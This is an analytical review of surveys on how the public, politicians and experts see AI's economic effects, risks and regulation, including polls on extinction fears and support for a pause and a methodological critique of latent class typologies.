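Some of the politicians who will choose how to respond to AI's economic effects see AI differently from the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* uses parallel surveys and latent class analysis to compare 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents.

The politicians most often saw technology as complementing workers and favoured long-term policies. Constituents were more likely to see it as replacing workers and wanted protection against short-term harm. So the two main accounts from the earlier survey, and the policies that go with them, appeared again among both politicians and the public. This supports the distinction between Complementers and Substituters, but not the full set of four types, because the study's abstract describes only these two accounts.

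Politicians were still more optimistic than their constituents after the researchers adjusted for the main differences in the make-up of the two groups, so factors such as education or income are unlikely to be the only explanation. Holding office may make people more optimistic because a councillor thinks about the local economy as a whole, while a constituent thinks about one job. Optimistic people may also be more likely to run for office. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

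Local experience also seems to matter. Politicians in communities with heavy earlier automation were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits. The researchers suggest that political support for AI could decline as its effects on work become more visible. That is plausible, but heavily automated places also differ from others in their industries and history, and politicians there may be reacting to decades of factory closures that had several causes.

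A council that sees AI as a tool for workers may offer training to residents who expect their jobs to disappear before they complete it. Most people in the earlier survey favoured retraining, so the council might assume that residents agree with its approach and not notice that they also wanted something quicker.

### Compared with typologies based on concern

Typologies based on general concern mostly predict how much regulation people want. The causal-belief typology is more useful because it also predicts what kind of policy they want. In the Pew data, the two most worried classes supported more regulation about equally, so knowing a person's class barely helped predict which remedy they preferred. Knowing whether someone is a Complementer or a Substituter helps at least somewhat to predict whether they would rather help workers adapt or slow job losses.

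The test is also fairer than it would be for Rafe and colleagues' classes or the Six Americas, whose indicators already included views on what government should do. Borwein and colleagues formed their types from beliefs about AI's effects and then looked at policy and voting, so a link between the types and either outcome does not come from asking nearly the same question twice.

The finding would be more impressive if the types predicted policy views better than two simpler measures, a person's party and a single score for how good or bad they expect AI's economic effects to be. Complementers and Substituters sit at opposite ends of such a score, so it might predict policy views nearly as well as the types do. It would do worse if Skeptics and Uncertains wanted different policies, since both would fall near the middle. The team mostly describes the policy preferences of Complementers and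 Substituters, so the case for four types instead of a scale is still weak.

### What the questions about work leave out

Respondents in the 2023 survey ranked job loss above every other concern about AI, including military use, so work was a sensible subject for a typology. But the questions that define the four types do not cover whether people could lose control of AI, and they measure beliefs about AI's capabilities only indirectly. Someone can be a Substituter without expecting AI to match human workers, because a company may replace good staff with a mediocre system to save money.

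The types also don't correspond to the experts' two camps. A Substituter may fear AI because they see it as a tool that employers control completely. A Complementer would disagree with the Substituter about almost everything in the survey, but may share the safety researchers' main worry. They may expect AI to raise wages for twenty years and then escape control.

This gap is large because many Americans take the possibility of disaster seriously. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. That dispute is about safety and national rivalry, so a person's views on wages and prices may not predict well which side they take.

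According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, almost nobody favours slowing the pace of AI itself, but the policies it lists from the experiment do not include slowing AI, except perhaps through regulation. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Support for "heavy regulation" is also ambiguous, since one person may want it to protect jobs and another to prevent a catastrophe.

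Magistro plans to repeat a short version of the survey four times over 18 months. Adding a question about losing control of AI would show whether Substituters fear this more than Complementers do, or whether that fear is separate from economic worries.

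## Whether people's beliefs about capability, danger and remedies go together

The simplest account of how beliefs about AI fit together is that people who expect very powerful AI fear it, and people who fear it want to slow it down. If this is right, a person's answer to one question about AI's future abilities should predict a good deal about their policy views.

The chain is only as strong as its links. If beliefs about capability affect policy views only through fear, the correlation between the two ends is

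r(capability, remedy) = r(capability, danger) × r(danger, remedy).

If two beliefs are related only through a third, and each correlates with the third at 0.6, they would correlate with each other at 0.36. If those correlations were 0.2 and 0.6, the result would be only 0.12. Field linked experts' beliefs that correlated at 0.25 or more, which is a low threshold. Larger surveys of the public allow a better test of whether these beliefs go together.

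### Do people who expect powerful AI fear it?

Many people expect very capable AI without expecting disaster. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023. It estimated that 67% of the public thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. Only 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. So at least 45% held the first belief without the second.

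Differences by age and sex also don't fit the pattern in which people who expect more capable AI see more danger and want stronger remedies. Older people were more doubtful than younger people that AI would surpass human intelligence and less inclined to think it would cause extinction, yet they were the most supportive of a pause in AI research. Women were more doubtful than men about superhuman AI, but also more supportive of a pause.

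People's beliefs about what AI will be able to do are hard to measure. In the Sentience Institute's mid-2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the median American respondent expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five, but the survey did not define either term.

For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedish adults in 2024 whether AI would lead to machines that could do all jobs as well as humans. About 72% said it never would. Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave full automation of all occupations the same chance only by 2116.

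More of the Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected AI to do all jobs (28.4%), so at least 5% expected the first but not the second. They may have thought this through, since a machine could outthink people and still lack the skills for some jobs, such as nursing. Or they may have associated the word "superintelligent" more with dangerous machines in films than with a level of ability.

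The Swedish team used latent class analysis to sort people into optimists (46.7%), ambivalents (42.2%) and sceptics (11.2%). Fears about AI tended to go together. Between 65% and 70% of the ambivalents expected each of three bad outcomes (mass unemployment, serious damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence), compared with 11% to 21% of the optimists. If answers are independent of one another within each class, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between expecting mass unemployment and expecting uncontrollable superintelligence, but almost none between expecting medical breakthroughs and expecting uncontrollable superintelligence.

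The team left the question about all jobs out of this analysis because the outcome was neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so the classes cannot show whether people who expect human-level AI are more often optimistic or afraid.

People's guesses about timing are more closely connected. Among Swedes who expected both AI that can do all jobs and uncontrollable superintelligence, the dates they expected for the two correlated at 0.70. But every pair of dates in the survey correlated at 0.37 or more, including those for mass unemployment and medical breakthroughs, so some people seem to expect every development sooner, whether good or bad.

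### What experts and the public expect

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed correlations. It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 according to the abstract) and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person judged 15 developments drawn at random from a list of 71, which included AI creating many jobs and AI considering humans a threat. They rated how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

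| Correlation across people | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and risk | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood and overall value | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Risk and overall value | −0.75 | −0.42 |
| Benefit and overall value | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Members of the public who thought these AI developments were more likely also saw more risk, but the correlation explains only about 4% of the variation in perceived risk. Among experts, the same correlation could easily be due to chance. Experts who expected more from AI were more likely to be enthusiastic about it.

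These figures are an imperfect test of the chain. Some of the 71 developments are harms, such as AI destroying humanity, so the likelihood ratings do not measure beliefs about capability alone. Each person also saw a different set of 15, so part of every correlation may reflect which developments they happened to see.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how people weigh risk against benefit. On a scale from −100 to +100, a 10-point rise in perceived risk went with a fall in overall value of 3.6 points among the public and 2.0 points among experts. The same rise in perceived benefit went with a gain of 7.0 points among the public and 6.2 among experts. The public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and experts gave it about a third as much.

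Converse expected beliefs to be most strongly linked among people who follow a subject closely, but in this survey the public's ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly linked than the experts'. A general liking or dislike of AI would produce this pattern, because someone who dislikes AI may rate every use as both dangerous and useless. Experts may be more willing to rate a development as both useful and risky.

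On average, experts thought the developments were more likely than the public did (25 versus 13 on the same scale) but less risky (19 versus 35). This suggests that expecting more from AI is not enough to make people afraid of it. Experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, and much more likely that it would improve health.

American voters are also more worried than experts. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 registered US voters. Participants rated 18 scenarios, from biased decisions to human extinction, on how likely they were in the next decade or two and how serious they would be. Voters gave higher ratings for both likelihood and seriousness. Both groups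 thought existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but would be worse if they happened.

Participants then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, keep its current pace, slow it or pause it indefinitely. Voters more often wanted to slow it, while experts more often wanted to maintain the pace or speed it up. So the more worried group more often wanted a stronger remedy, as the chain predicts. But this comparison between groups doesn't show that the voters who rated the risks highest also wanted to slow AI. The expert sample is also weak, since the team emailed 8,000 researchers to recruit 120.

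Voters and experts disagreed about the danger and the right pace, but they agreed much more about who should manage the risks. More than half of each group chose international treaties and organisations, while only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that voters linked the likelihoods of more kinds of risk than experts did. Voters who thought misuse of AI likely tended to think political trouble likely too, and those who expected political trouble tended to expect catastrophe. In both groups, though, people who thought an AI takeover of government would be very serious tended to think the same of civilisational collapse, with correlations of 0.74 among voters and 0.81 among experts.

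*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 US adults with those of 100 people whom *Time* magazine had named as influential in AI. The public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, whereas the influential group saw many benefits and called for regulation. Moreira and colleagues suspect that these calls deflect attention from the pursuit of profit, but motives can't be determined from their data. The influential group's views came from magazine interviews, where people choose their words for an audience.

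### How many people expect extinction, and how many want a pause?

Estimates of how many Americans expect AI to cause human extinction range from 9% to 48%, depending on the question. Questions about concern, or about whether a disaster is possible, produce figures of up to 63%.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
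| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov, 2023 | AI is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction (no time limit) | 44% |
| Sentience Institute, mid-2023 | Agree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 48% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, mid-2025 | Worried that AI could contribute to extinction | 43% |
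| Politico, reported in 2026 | There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |

The highest and lowest figures for 2023 come from surveys weeks apart, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain the difference. Rethink Priorities' question set a time limit and offered several degrees of likelihood. The Sentience Institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The average answer was 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly toward disagreement.

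The mid-2025 figure comes from a summary by Longterm Wiki. If YouGov's wording was similar in both years, concern about extinction hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The Politico figure is higher partly because people can see a "real possibility" of something they consider unlikely. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

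Far more people support a pause on AI than believe it will cause human extinction. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it, even though the question mentioned that some technology leaders were against it. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support with different wordings. In the AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train it.

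More recent polls find similar caution. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both positions. A person could consistently want a pause now and slow development afterwards, but the overlap suggests that many people use "pause" to express a general wish for caution.

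The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) supports that reading. In its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, most preferred measures for deploying AI safely over an outright ban or no rules. Both organisations campaign or advise on AI policy, so the wording of their questions matters more than usual.

### Do people who fear AI want to slow it?

The link between perceived risk and support for restrictions on AI is much stronger than the link between perceived capability and fear. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* analysed the AIMS data and found that perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI explained only 6–8% of the variation in these policy views. Adding trust in government, companies and AI systems raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk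 raised it to 46%.

However, only one of the four questions about risk mentioned extinction. The others asked whether AI might harm the respondent, people in the United States, or future generations, and all three drew more agreement. The correlations therefore show that people who expect some kind of harm tend to want restrictions, but they don't show that fear of extinction drives this support. Some respondents may also agree with statements out of habit, which would inflate the results. One of the questions about slowing AI was worded in the opposite direction, which reduces this problem, but none of the questions about bans were.

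Rethink Priorities measured beliefs about extinction separately. People who thought extinction more likely were more supportive of a pause, as were those who worried more or expected AI to do more harm than good. But worry depended more on expecting harm in general than on expecting extinction, and least of all on expecting superhuman intelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction may be a poor motivator because people avoid thinking about death, have trouble imagining exponential growth, and can't easily connect the scenario with their own lives.

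Multiplying Brauner and colleagues' correlation of 0.21 for the public by the AIMS correlation of 0.60 would give a correlation of about 0.13 between expecting powerful AI and wanting to slow it. That would explain less than 2% of the variation. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different countries and different questions, but it shows why a person's forecast of AI's abilities is a poor guide to their policy views.

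Most polls cover one policy at a time, so they don't show what people would give up for it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and whether the rules would be national or international.

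People preferred proposals aimed at safety to those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other two features. This figure understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and in China it was too small to rule out chance.

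People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly, as did those who found its effects unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Left–right ideology made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals but could not randomise people's beliefs, so the experiment does not prove that seeing AI as a risk causes the preference. They also measured risk on a single scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so someone who expects both great benefits and great harm has to choose the middle.

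Brauner and colleagues found that people give more weight to benefits than to risks, while Lundgren and Tallberg found that people put safety ahead of innovation. These results are compatible, since a person may judge a technology mainly by its benefits and still think the purpose of regulation is to prevent harm. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had earlier found that expected benefit influences support for using AI but not support for governing it, which is consistent with this explanation.

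### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Typologies often put people who fear extinction and people who worry about bias or jobs in different camps. If the two concerns compete for attention, increasing one should reduce the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

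Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how serious they would be, with the questions varying between experiments.

In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The equivalent ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase could be due to chance once the number of tests is taken into account.

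One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher instead. The published figures from that experiment are compatible with a true decrease of up to about 0.2 points, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

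In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Ratings of the two kinds of harm also formed separate factors, which is direct evidence that they are distinct beliefs and that a person who holds one need not reject the other.

The experiments don't settle whether extinction warnings divert political attention from other AI risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the warnings could still affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Regulators have limited staff and must choose which risks to work on, whereas survey respondents can worry about all of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the warnings are to blame even when attention does shift. The release of ChatGPT could have caused both the rush of investment and the talk of extinction.

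### Why people want strict rules without expecting catastrophe

In the Rethink Priorities figures, 51% supported a pause and only 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, so at least 29% of the public supported a pause without considering extinction that likely. They made up more than half of the pause's supporters.

Supporting a precaution against something unlikely is not inconsistent. Suppose a person thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the cost of delaying AI, and that a delay would halve the chance of it. If p is the chance of catastrophe without the delay, the delay is worth its cost when

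p × ½ × 100 > 1,

or whenever p is above 2%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might call extinction "slightly likely" in a poll and still have a good reason to support a pause.

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they favoured unrestricted innovation or the precautionary principle (roughly, that a new technology should be shown to be safe before people use it).

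Others distrust the people building AI. In the AIMS data, people who trusted AI companies less tended to support slowing AI more (a correlation of −0.41). A person can think the technology is manageable but doubt that these companies will manage it well. GovAI found that the public often has only low or middling trust in governments too, so distrust of companies does not always lead to support for government action.

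Many people also worry about other harms. Substituters favour heavy regulation because they expect AI to eliminate jobs. A quarter of Americans think creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, so they can want it stopped without expecting a disaster.

Worrying about a harm from AI gives someone a reason to support a remedy only if the remedy would reduce that harm. Banning AI smarter than humans might protect jobs that less capable AI couldn't do. It would do little about deepfakes, which existing models can produce, so a person who worries only about deepfakes has no obvious reason to support the ban.

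Some answers are inconsistent. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These figures total more than 100%, which suggests that some people agreed with both statements. Their support for slowing AI may mostly reflect a tendency to agree with survey statements.

Polls also make strict remedies seem to have few drawbacks when the questions leave those drawbacks out. When the Politico poll mentioned the prospect of falling behind other countries, respondents were split on slowing down AI development.

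## Whether the groups are distinct types or degrees of concern

People who fear AI tend to want restrictions on it, and this would be true whether the public consisted of separate groups or people differed only in how worried they were, as in the invented Town A. Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans form separate groups. They argue that people combine worry, trust and views on regulation in different ways, so an average hides what matters. If they are right, members of different groups should differ in more than their level of worry, and relatively few people should fall between the groups.

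A simpler account is that people differ only in how concerned they are about AI. Two equally concerned people should then give much the same answers to other questions, apart from chance and personal quirks.

Opinion might instead vary on two scales, one for how much harm people expect from AI and one for how much benefit. People could then expect a great deal of both, but they would still differ only by degree on each scale.

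### How a smooth scale can produce classes

Latent class analysis (LCA) treats any correlation between two answers as the result of differences between classes. If the correlation actually comes from a continuous scale, LCA divides that scale into sections and counts each section as a class.

In a hypothetical town, people's concern scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there are no distinct groups. Each resident answers five yes/no questions about AI's dangers, and their chance of saying yes to each one equals their score. A randomly chosen resident is then equally likely to say yes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

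A model with three classes predicts exactly the same answers. In this model, 27.8% of people are "Unworried" and say yes to each question with probability 0.113, 44.4% are "Undecided" and say yes with probability 0.5, and 27.8% are "Worried" and say yes with probability 0.887.

| Number of "yes" answers | Unworried | Undecided | Worried | All three classes | Smooth scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
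| 0 | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13.9% | 0.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 13.9% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The two models match exactly for every possible set of answers, so even a survey of a million people could not distinguish them. The number of classes needed also depends on the length of the questionnaire. In this town, K classes can exactly reproduce the answers to at most 2K − 1 questions, so seven questions would require four classes and nine would require five. In a small sample, fewer classes would seem to fit well enough.

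Simulations with more realistic data give similar results. In *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, Lubke and Neale (2006) simulated 100 sets of answers to ten questions from about 200 people who differed only on one continuous scale. A researcher comparing only class models would have chosen three classes over two, with no obvious sign of a mistake in the output. When the comparison included models with continuous scales, the true model had the best BIC 93% of the time.

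They also simulated populations with two real classes whose members differed by degree within each class. Class-only models then indicated too many classes, often four, the most they tried. The risk of this error was greatest in large samples, where a researcher can detect even small misfits and adds classes to remove them.

Lubke and Neale built on work by the psychologists Bauer and Curran, who showed in 2003 that models of change over time can produce extra classes when the data do not follow the bell curve the model assumes within each class. In 2004, Bauer and Curran gave examples of false classes that appeared because the analysis used only class models when the real differences were continuous.

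In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén responded to Bauer and Curran's 2003 argument with new statistical tests and principles for checking whether classes make sense. His example used pupils' progress in mathematics from grades 7 to 10 to predict who would drop out of high school. Predicting a separate outcome in this way can show that classes are useful, but a plain score for progress in mathematics might predict dropping out just as well.

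Researchers can also miss real classes. When Lubke and Neale simulated two classes 1.5 standard deviations apart, the BIC never ranked the true model first, and on average it favoured a single continuous scale. When the classes were 3 standard deviations apart, it ranked the true model first 97% of the time. So if a continuous model beats a class model in a survey of opinion about AI, that is good evidence against sharply separate types but weaker evidence against overlapping ones.

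### The four classes in the Pew data

Rafe and colleagues fitted models with one to seven classes to their nine questions and chose four.

| Classes | BIC | Improvement over one class fewer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,064 | | |
| 2 | 103,665 | 10,399 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 100,067 | 3,598 | 0.817 |
| 4 | 98,939 | 1,128 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 98,252 | 687 | 0.839 |
| 6 | 97,686 | 566 | 0.798 |
| 7 | 97,584 | 102 | 0.789 |

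The BIC was still falling at seven classes, and both likelihood-ratio tests favoured adding a class at every step. Rafe and colleagues chose four because the improvement shrank by 39% after the fourth class, which they call a clear "elbow". But it had shrunk by 69% after the third class, so the elbow criterion supports three classes at least as well. They rejected five classes because the smallest would have contained only 1.5% of the sample, or about 80 people. That rule makes sense for a campaign, which can do little with so small an audience, but it does not show that the other four classes are real.

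The model also fails to account for many of the correlations between answers, since 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violate its assumption of local independence. Rafe and colleagues attribute the violations to answer formats and say they fall into two blocks, the six questions about specific worries and the three about excitement, trust and regulation. But the two blocks contain only 18 pairs (15 among the six questions and 3 among the three), so at least eight of the 26 violations must link a question about worry to one of the other three, which use different answer options.

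A continuous scale of concern would explain these violations. If the "very concerned" class is only a section of such a scale, people near the top of that section will be more worried than people near the bottom, and probably less trusting too. Answers about worry and trust will therefore correlate within the class.

The content of the classes also suggests that they are degrees of concern. Three classes, which together make up 89% of the sample, differ mainly in whether their members typically answered "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" concerned, and distrust of AI rises in the same order. Part of the difference between "very" and "extremely" may come from how readily people choose the strongest option. Rafe and colleagues describe their typology as "a finer-grained decomposition of the concern dimension" compared with Bao and colleagues' groups.

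### The case that the four classes are real

Rafe and colleagues did more to check their classes than most studies of AI opinion. They left out each of the nine questions in turn and found the same four-class structure every time, with no class's share changing by more than 8.5 percentage points. They also ran the analysis with 50 to 1,000 random starting points and always reached the same solution.

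These checks show that the result does not depend on any one question or starting point, but data from a continuous scale would also pass them. In the invented town, the same three classes would still fit perfectly if a researcher dropped any one of the five questions, because the other four would measure the same scale.

The entropy of 0.819 means that the model sorts most people clearly, and it puts 86% to 95% of each class's members in the right class. But people can be easy to sort even when the categories are arbitrary. Although height is continuous, a researcher with a good tape measure could divide adults into short, medium and tall with few errors. In the town, the entropy is 0.55 with five yes/no questions, but it would approach 1 if the survey asked many more questions and the researcher kept three classes.

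Rafe and colleagues also fitted four classes separately to Republicans and Democrats and compared the resulting profiles using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which equals 1 when two profiles have the same shape. The average was 0.96, but the lowest value was 0.79, below the 0.85 they had set as the minimum acceptable value. They still counted this check as passed. At least one profile therefore looks somewhat different in the two parties.

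Their best evidence against a single scale of concern comes from a question about self-driving cars. Respondents compared AI's driving with people's, from 1 (AI much better) to 4 (humans much better). If the answers depended only on concern about AI, the average should rise steadily from the least worried class to the most worried.

| Class, from least to most worried | Average rating | Standard error |
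|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 2.32 | 0.09 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 2.64 | 0.06 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 2.47 | 0.03 |
| Extreme Alarm | 2.42 | 0.03 |

The ratings rise and then fall. The gap of 0.22 between the Moderate Skeptics and the Extreme Alarm class is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Rafe and colleagues attribute the pattern to trust in AI, but trust cannot explain why the most distrustful class did not rate AI's driving lowest.

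They also suggest that the Extreme Alarm class may see the roads as unsafe in general, which seems more likely. That class was also the most worried about road hazards, so its members may distrust AI and still think it would drive at least as well as other people. This explanation doesn't require separate types. If a generally anxious person worries about both AI and other drivers, the two worries will push the rating in opposite directions, and the average can rise and then fall along a single scale of anxiety. The driving result therefore rules out a straight-line relationship between concern and opinion, but it does not establish that there are four kinds of people.

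### Evidence for more than one dimension

Questionnaires on general attitudes to AI differ in whether they treat positive and negative attitudes as separate. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) scores them separately, while the twelve-item ATTARI-12 gives a single score from unfavourable to favourable. Separate scores are useful only if they provide different information, and some of the apparent difference between them can come from people who agree with positive and negative statements alike.

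Earlier surveys give mixed evidence on how separate perceived risk and perceived benefit are. The two were closely linked among the German public in Brauner and colleagues' survey, less so among the German experts, and hardly at all among the American AI scientists in Bao's survey. Measuring them on separate scales is therefore more important for experts than for the public.

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, and measured the perceived risks and benefits of AI separately. In January 2026, respondents judged six military uses of AI, ranging from non-lethal decision support to weapons that kill without human control. People who saw more benefit in AI were much more supportive of these uses. People who saw more risk were also more supportive, though the researchers had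 expected them to be less so.

Separate scores for the risks and benefits people expect from AI are more informative than a single scale from hostile to favourable. A single scale would treat people who expect great benefits and great risks like those who expect little of either, but the nine-country results suggest that the first group would be more willing to accept military AI. Jungherr and colleagues think some people may see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. Another possibility is that people who think AI is powerful rate its risks, benefits and military value highly.

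Measuring attitudes to particular uses of AI may take more than two scales. Urbina and Smirnov (2024), in *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics*, applied factor analysis to more than 50 questions from a November 2021 Pew survey of over 5,000 US adults. They found 12 factors that together explained about 60% of the variation, and most correlations between factors were low to moderate. Opinion on facial recognition alone split into four factors: public surveillance, bias, policing and commercial uses. Someone could accept the police using facial recognition to find a suspect but object to a shop using it to track customers.

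Twelve factors is probably too many. Urbina and Smirnov decided how many to keep partly by requiring eigenvalues above 1, a lenient rule that tends to keep too many when there are many questions. Surveys also usually ask about one subject at a time, which can make answers on that subject resemble one another. But even six factors would be hard to reconcile with a single attitude to AI. The result does not support distinct types of people, because the factors group beliefs rather than people.

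Two continuous scales could also account for most of the groups in Bao and colleagues' typology. On a graph of risk against benefit, the negative, ambivalent and indifferent groups are at three corners, and the tepid and ambiguous groups are nearer the middle. Latent class analysis could divide an even spread of people across that graph into similar groups. The ambivalent group is therefore evidence against a single scale, but not against two scales.

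### Does the public share one set of answers?

Cultural consensus theory, which the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and two colleagues set out in 1986, is a way to assess whether a population has a shared view at all. It resembles marking a test without the answer key. If pupils who know the subject tend to give the same answers, a teacher can work out the key from their agreement and then mark each pupil against it. In a survey of beliefs, the key is the set of answers that a culture shares, and a person's mark is how closely they follow it. The model estimates both together, along with how difficult each question is.

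Researchers can also use the theory to test whether a population has more than one answer key. As in Q method, they correlate people rather than questions. If one pattern accounts for most of the agreement, the population shares a single key, and people differ mainly in how well they know it. If it takes several patterns to account for the agreement, the population contains several "cultures", each with its own key.

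Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, applied the theory to a September 2021 survey of 2,105 US adults. Its 62 items included possible benefits of AI, particular uses, trust in various regulators, and possible harms such as AI becoming conscious or uncontrollable. They used a version of the model that estimates the number of cultures from the data, and they found four, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. The table gives each culture's shared answer to the most divisive item in each of five sets of questions, from 0 (most negative about AI) to 1 (most positive).

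| Item | Culture 3 (218 people) | Culture 1 (1,217) | Culture 2 (504) | Culture 4 (166) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about less personal interaction | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| AI will bring smarter technology | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Automating manufacturing jobs is responsible | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Trust in universities to oversee AI standards | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
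| AI's role in threats to democracy | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Gürkan and Suchow conclude that Americans do not share one set of beliefs about responsible AI. That seems right, but it does not mean there are four cultures. The groups come in the same order on all five items, as they would if people differed only in how favourable they were to AI. Like LCA, the model includes no continuous scale from hostile to favourable, so it has to represent a spread of opinion as separate groups.

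Some of the pattern may come from how people filled in the survey. Cultures 3 and 4 are close to the ends of the scale on every item, which could mean that some people chose the first or last option each time. The theory can allow for such habits but may not remove them completely. The largest culture's score of 0.11 on smarter technology is also suspicious, because taken literally it means that more than half of Americans thought wider use of AI was very unlikely to make technology smarter. The scale for that question may have run opposite to the published description, with "very likely" at the bottom. If so, the constant order would partly reflect which end of the list people preferred.

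Culture 2 is the best evidence that the groups differ in more than their level of concern. Its members worried about many of AI's possible harms, yet thought AI was well regulated and trusted the institutions overseeing it. The Pew classes include no such group, because distrust rose with worry. Measuring worry and trust on separate scales could show whether people like this are a distinct type or simply score fairly high on both.

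### The comparison that would settle it

To decide between the three accounts, researchers would need to fit several kinds of model to the same people's answers: models with different numbers of classes, models with one and two continuous scales, and hybrids in which people belong to classes but also differ by degree within them. Rafe and colleagues fitted only the first kind, though they recommend that future studies try hybrids that allow answers to be related within a class.

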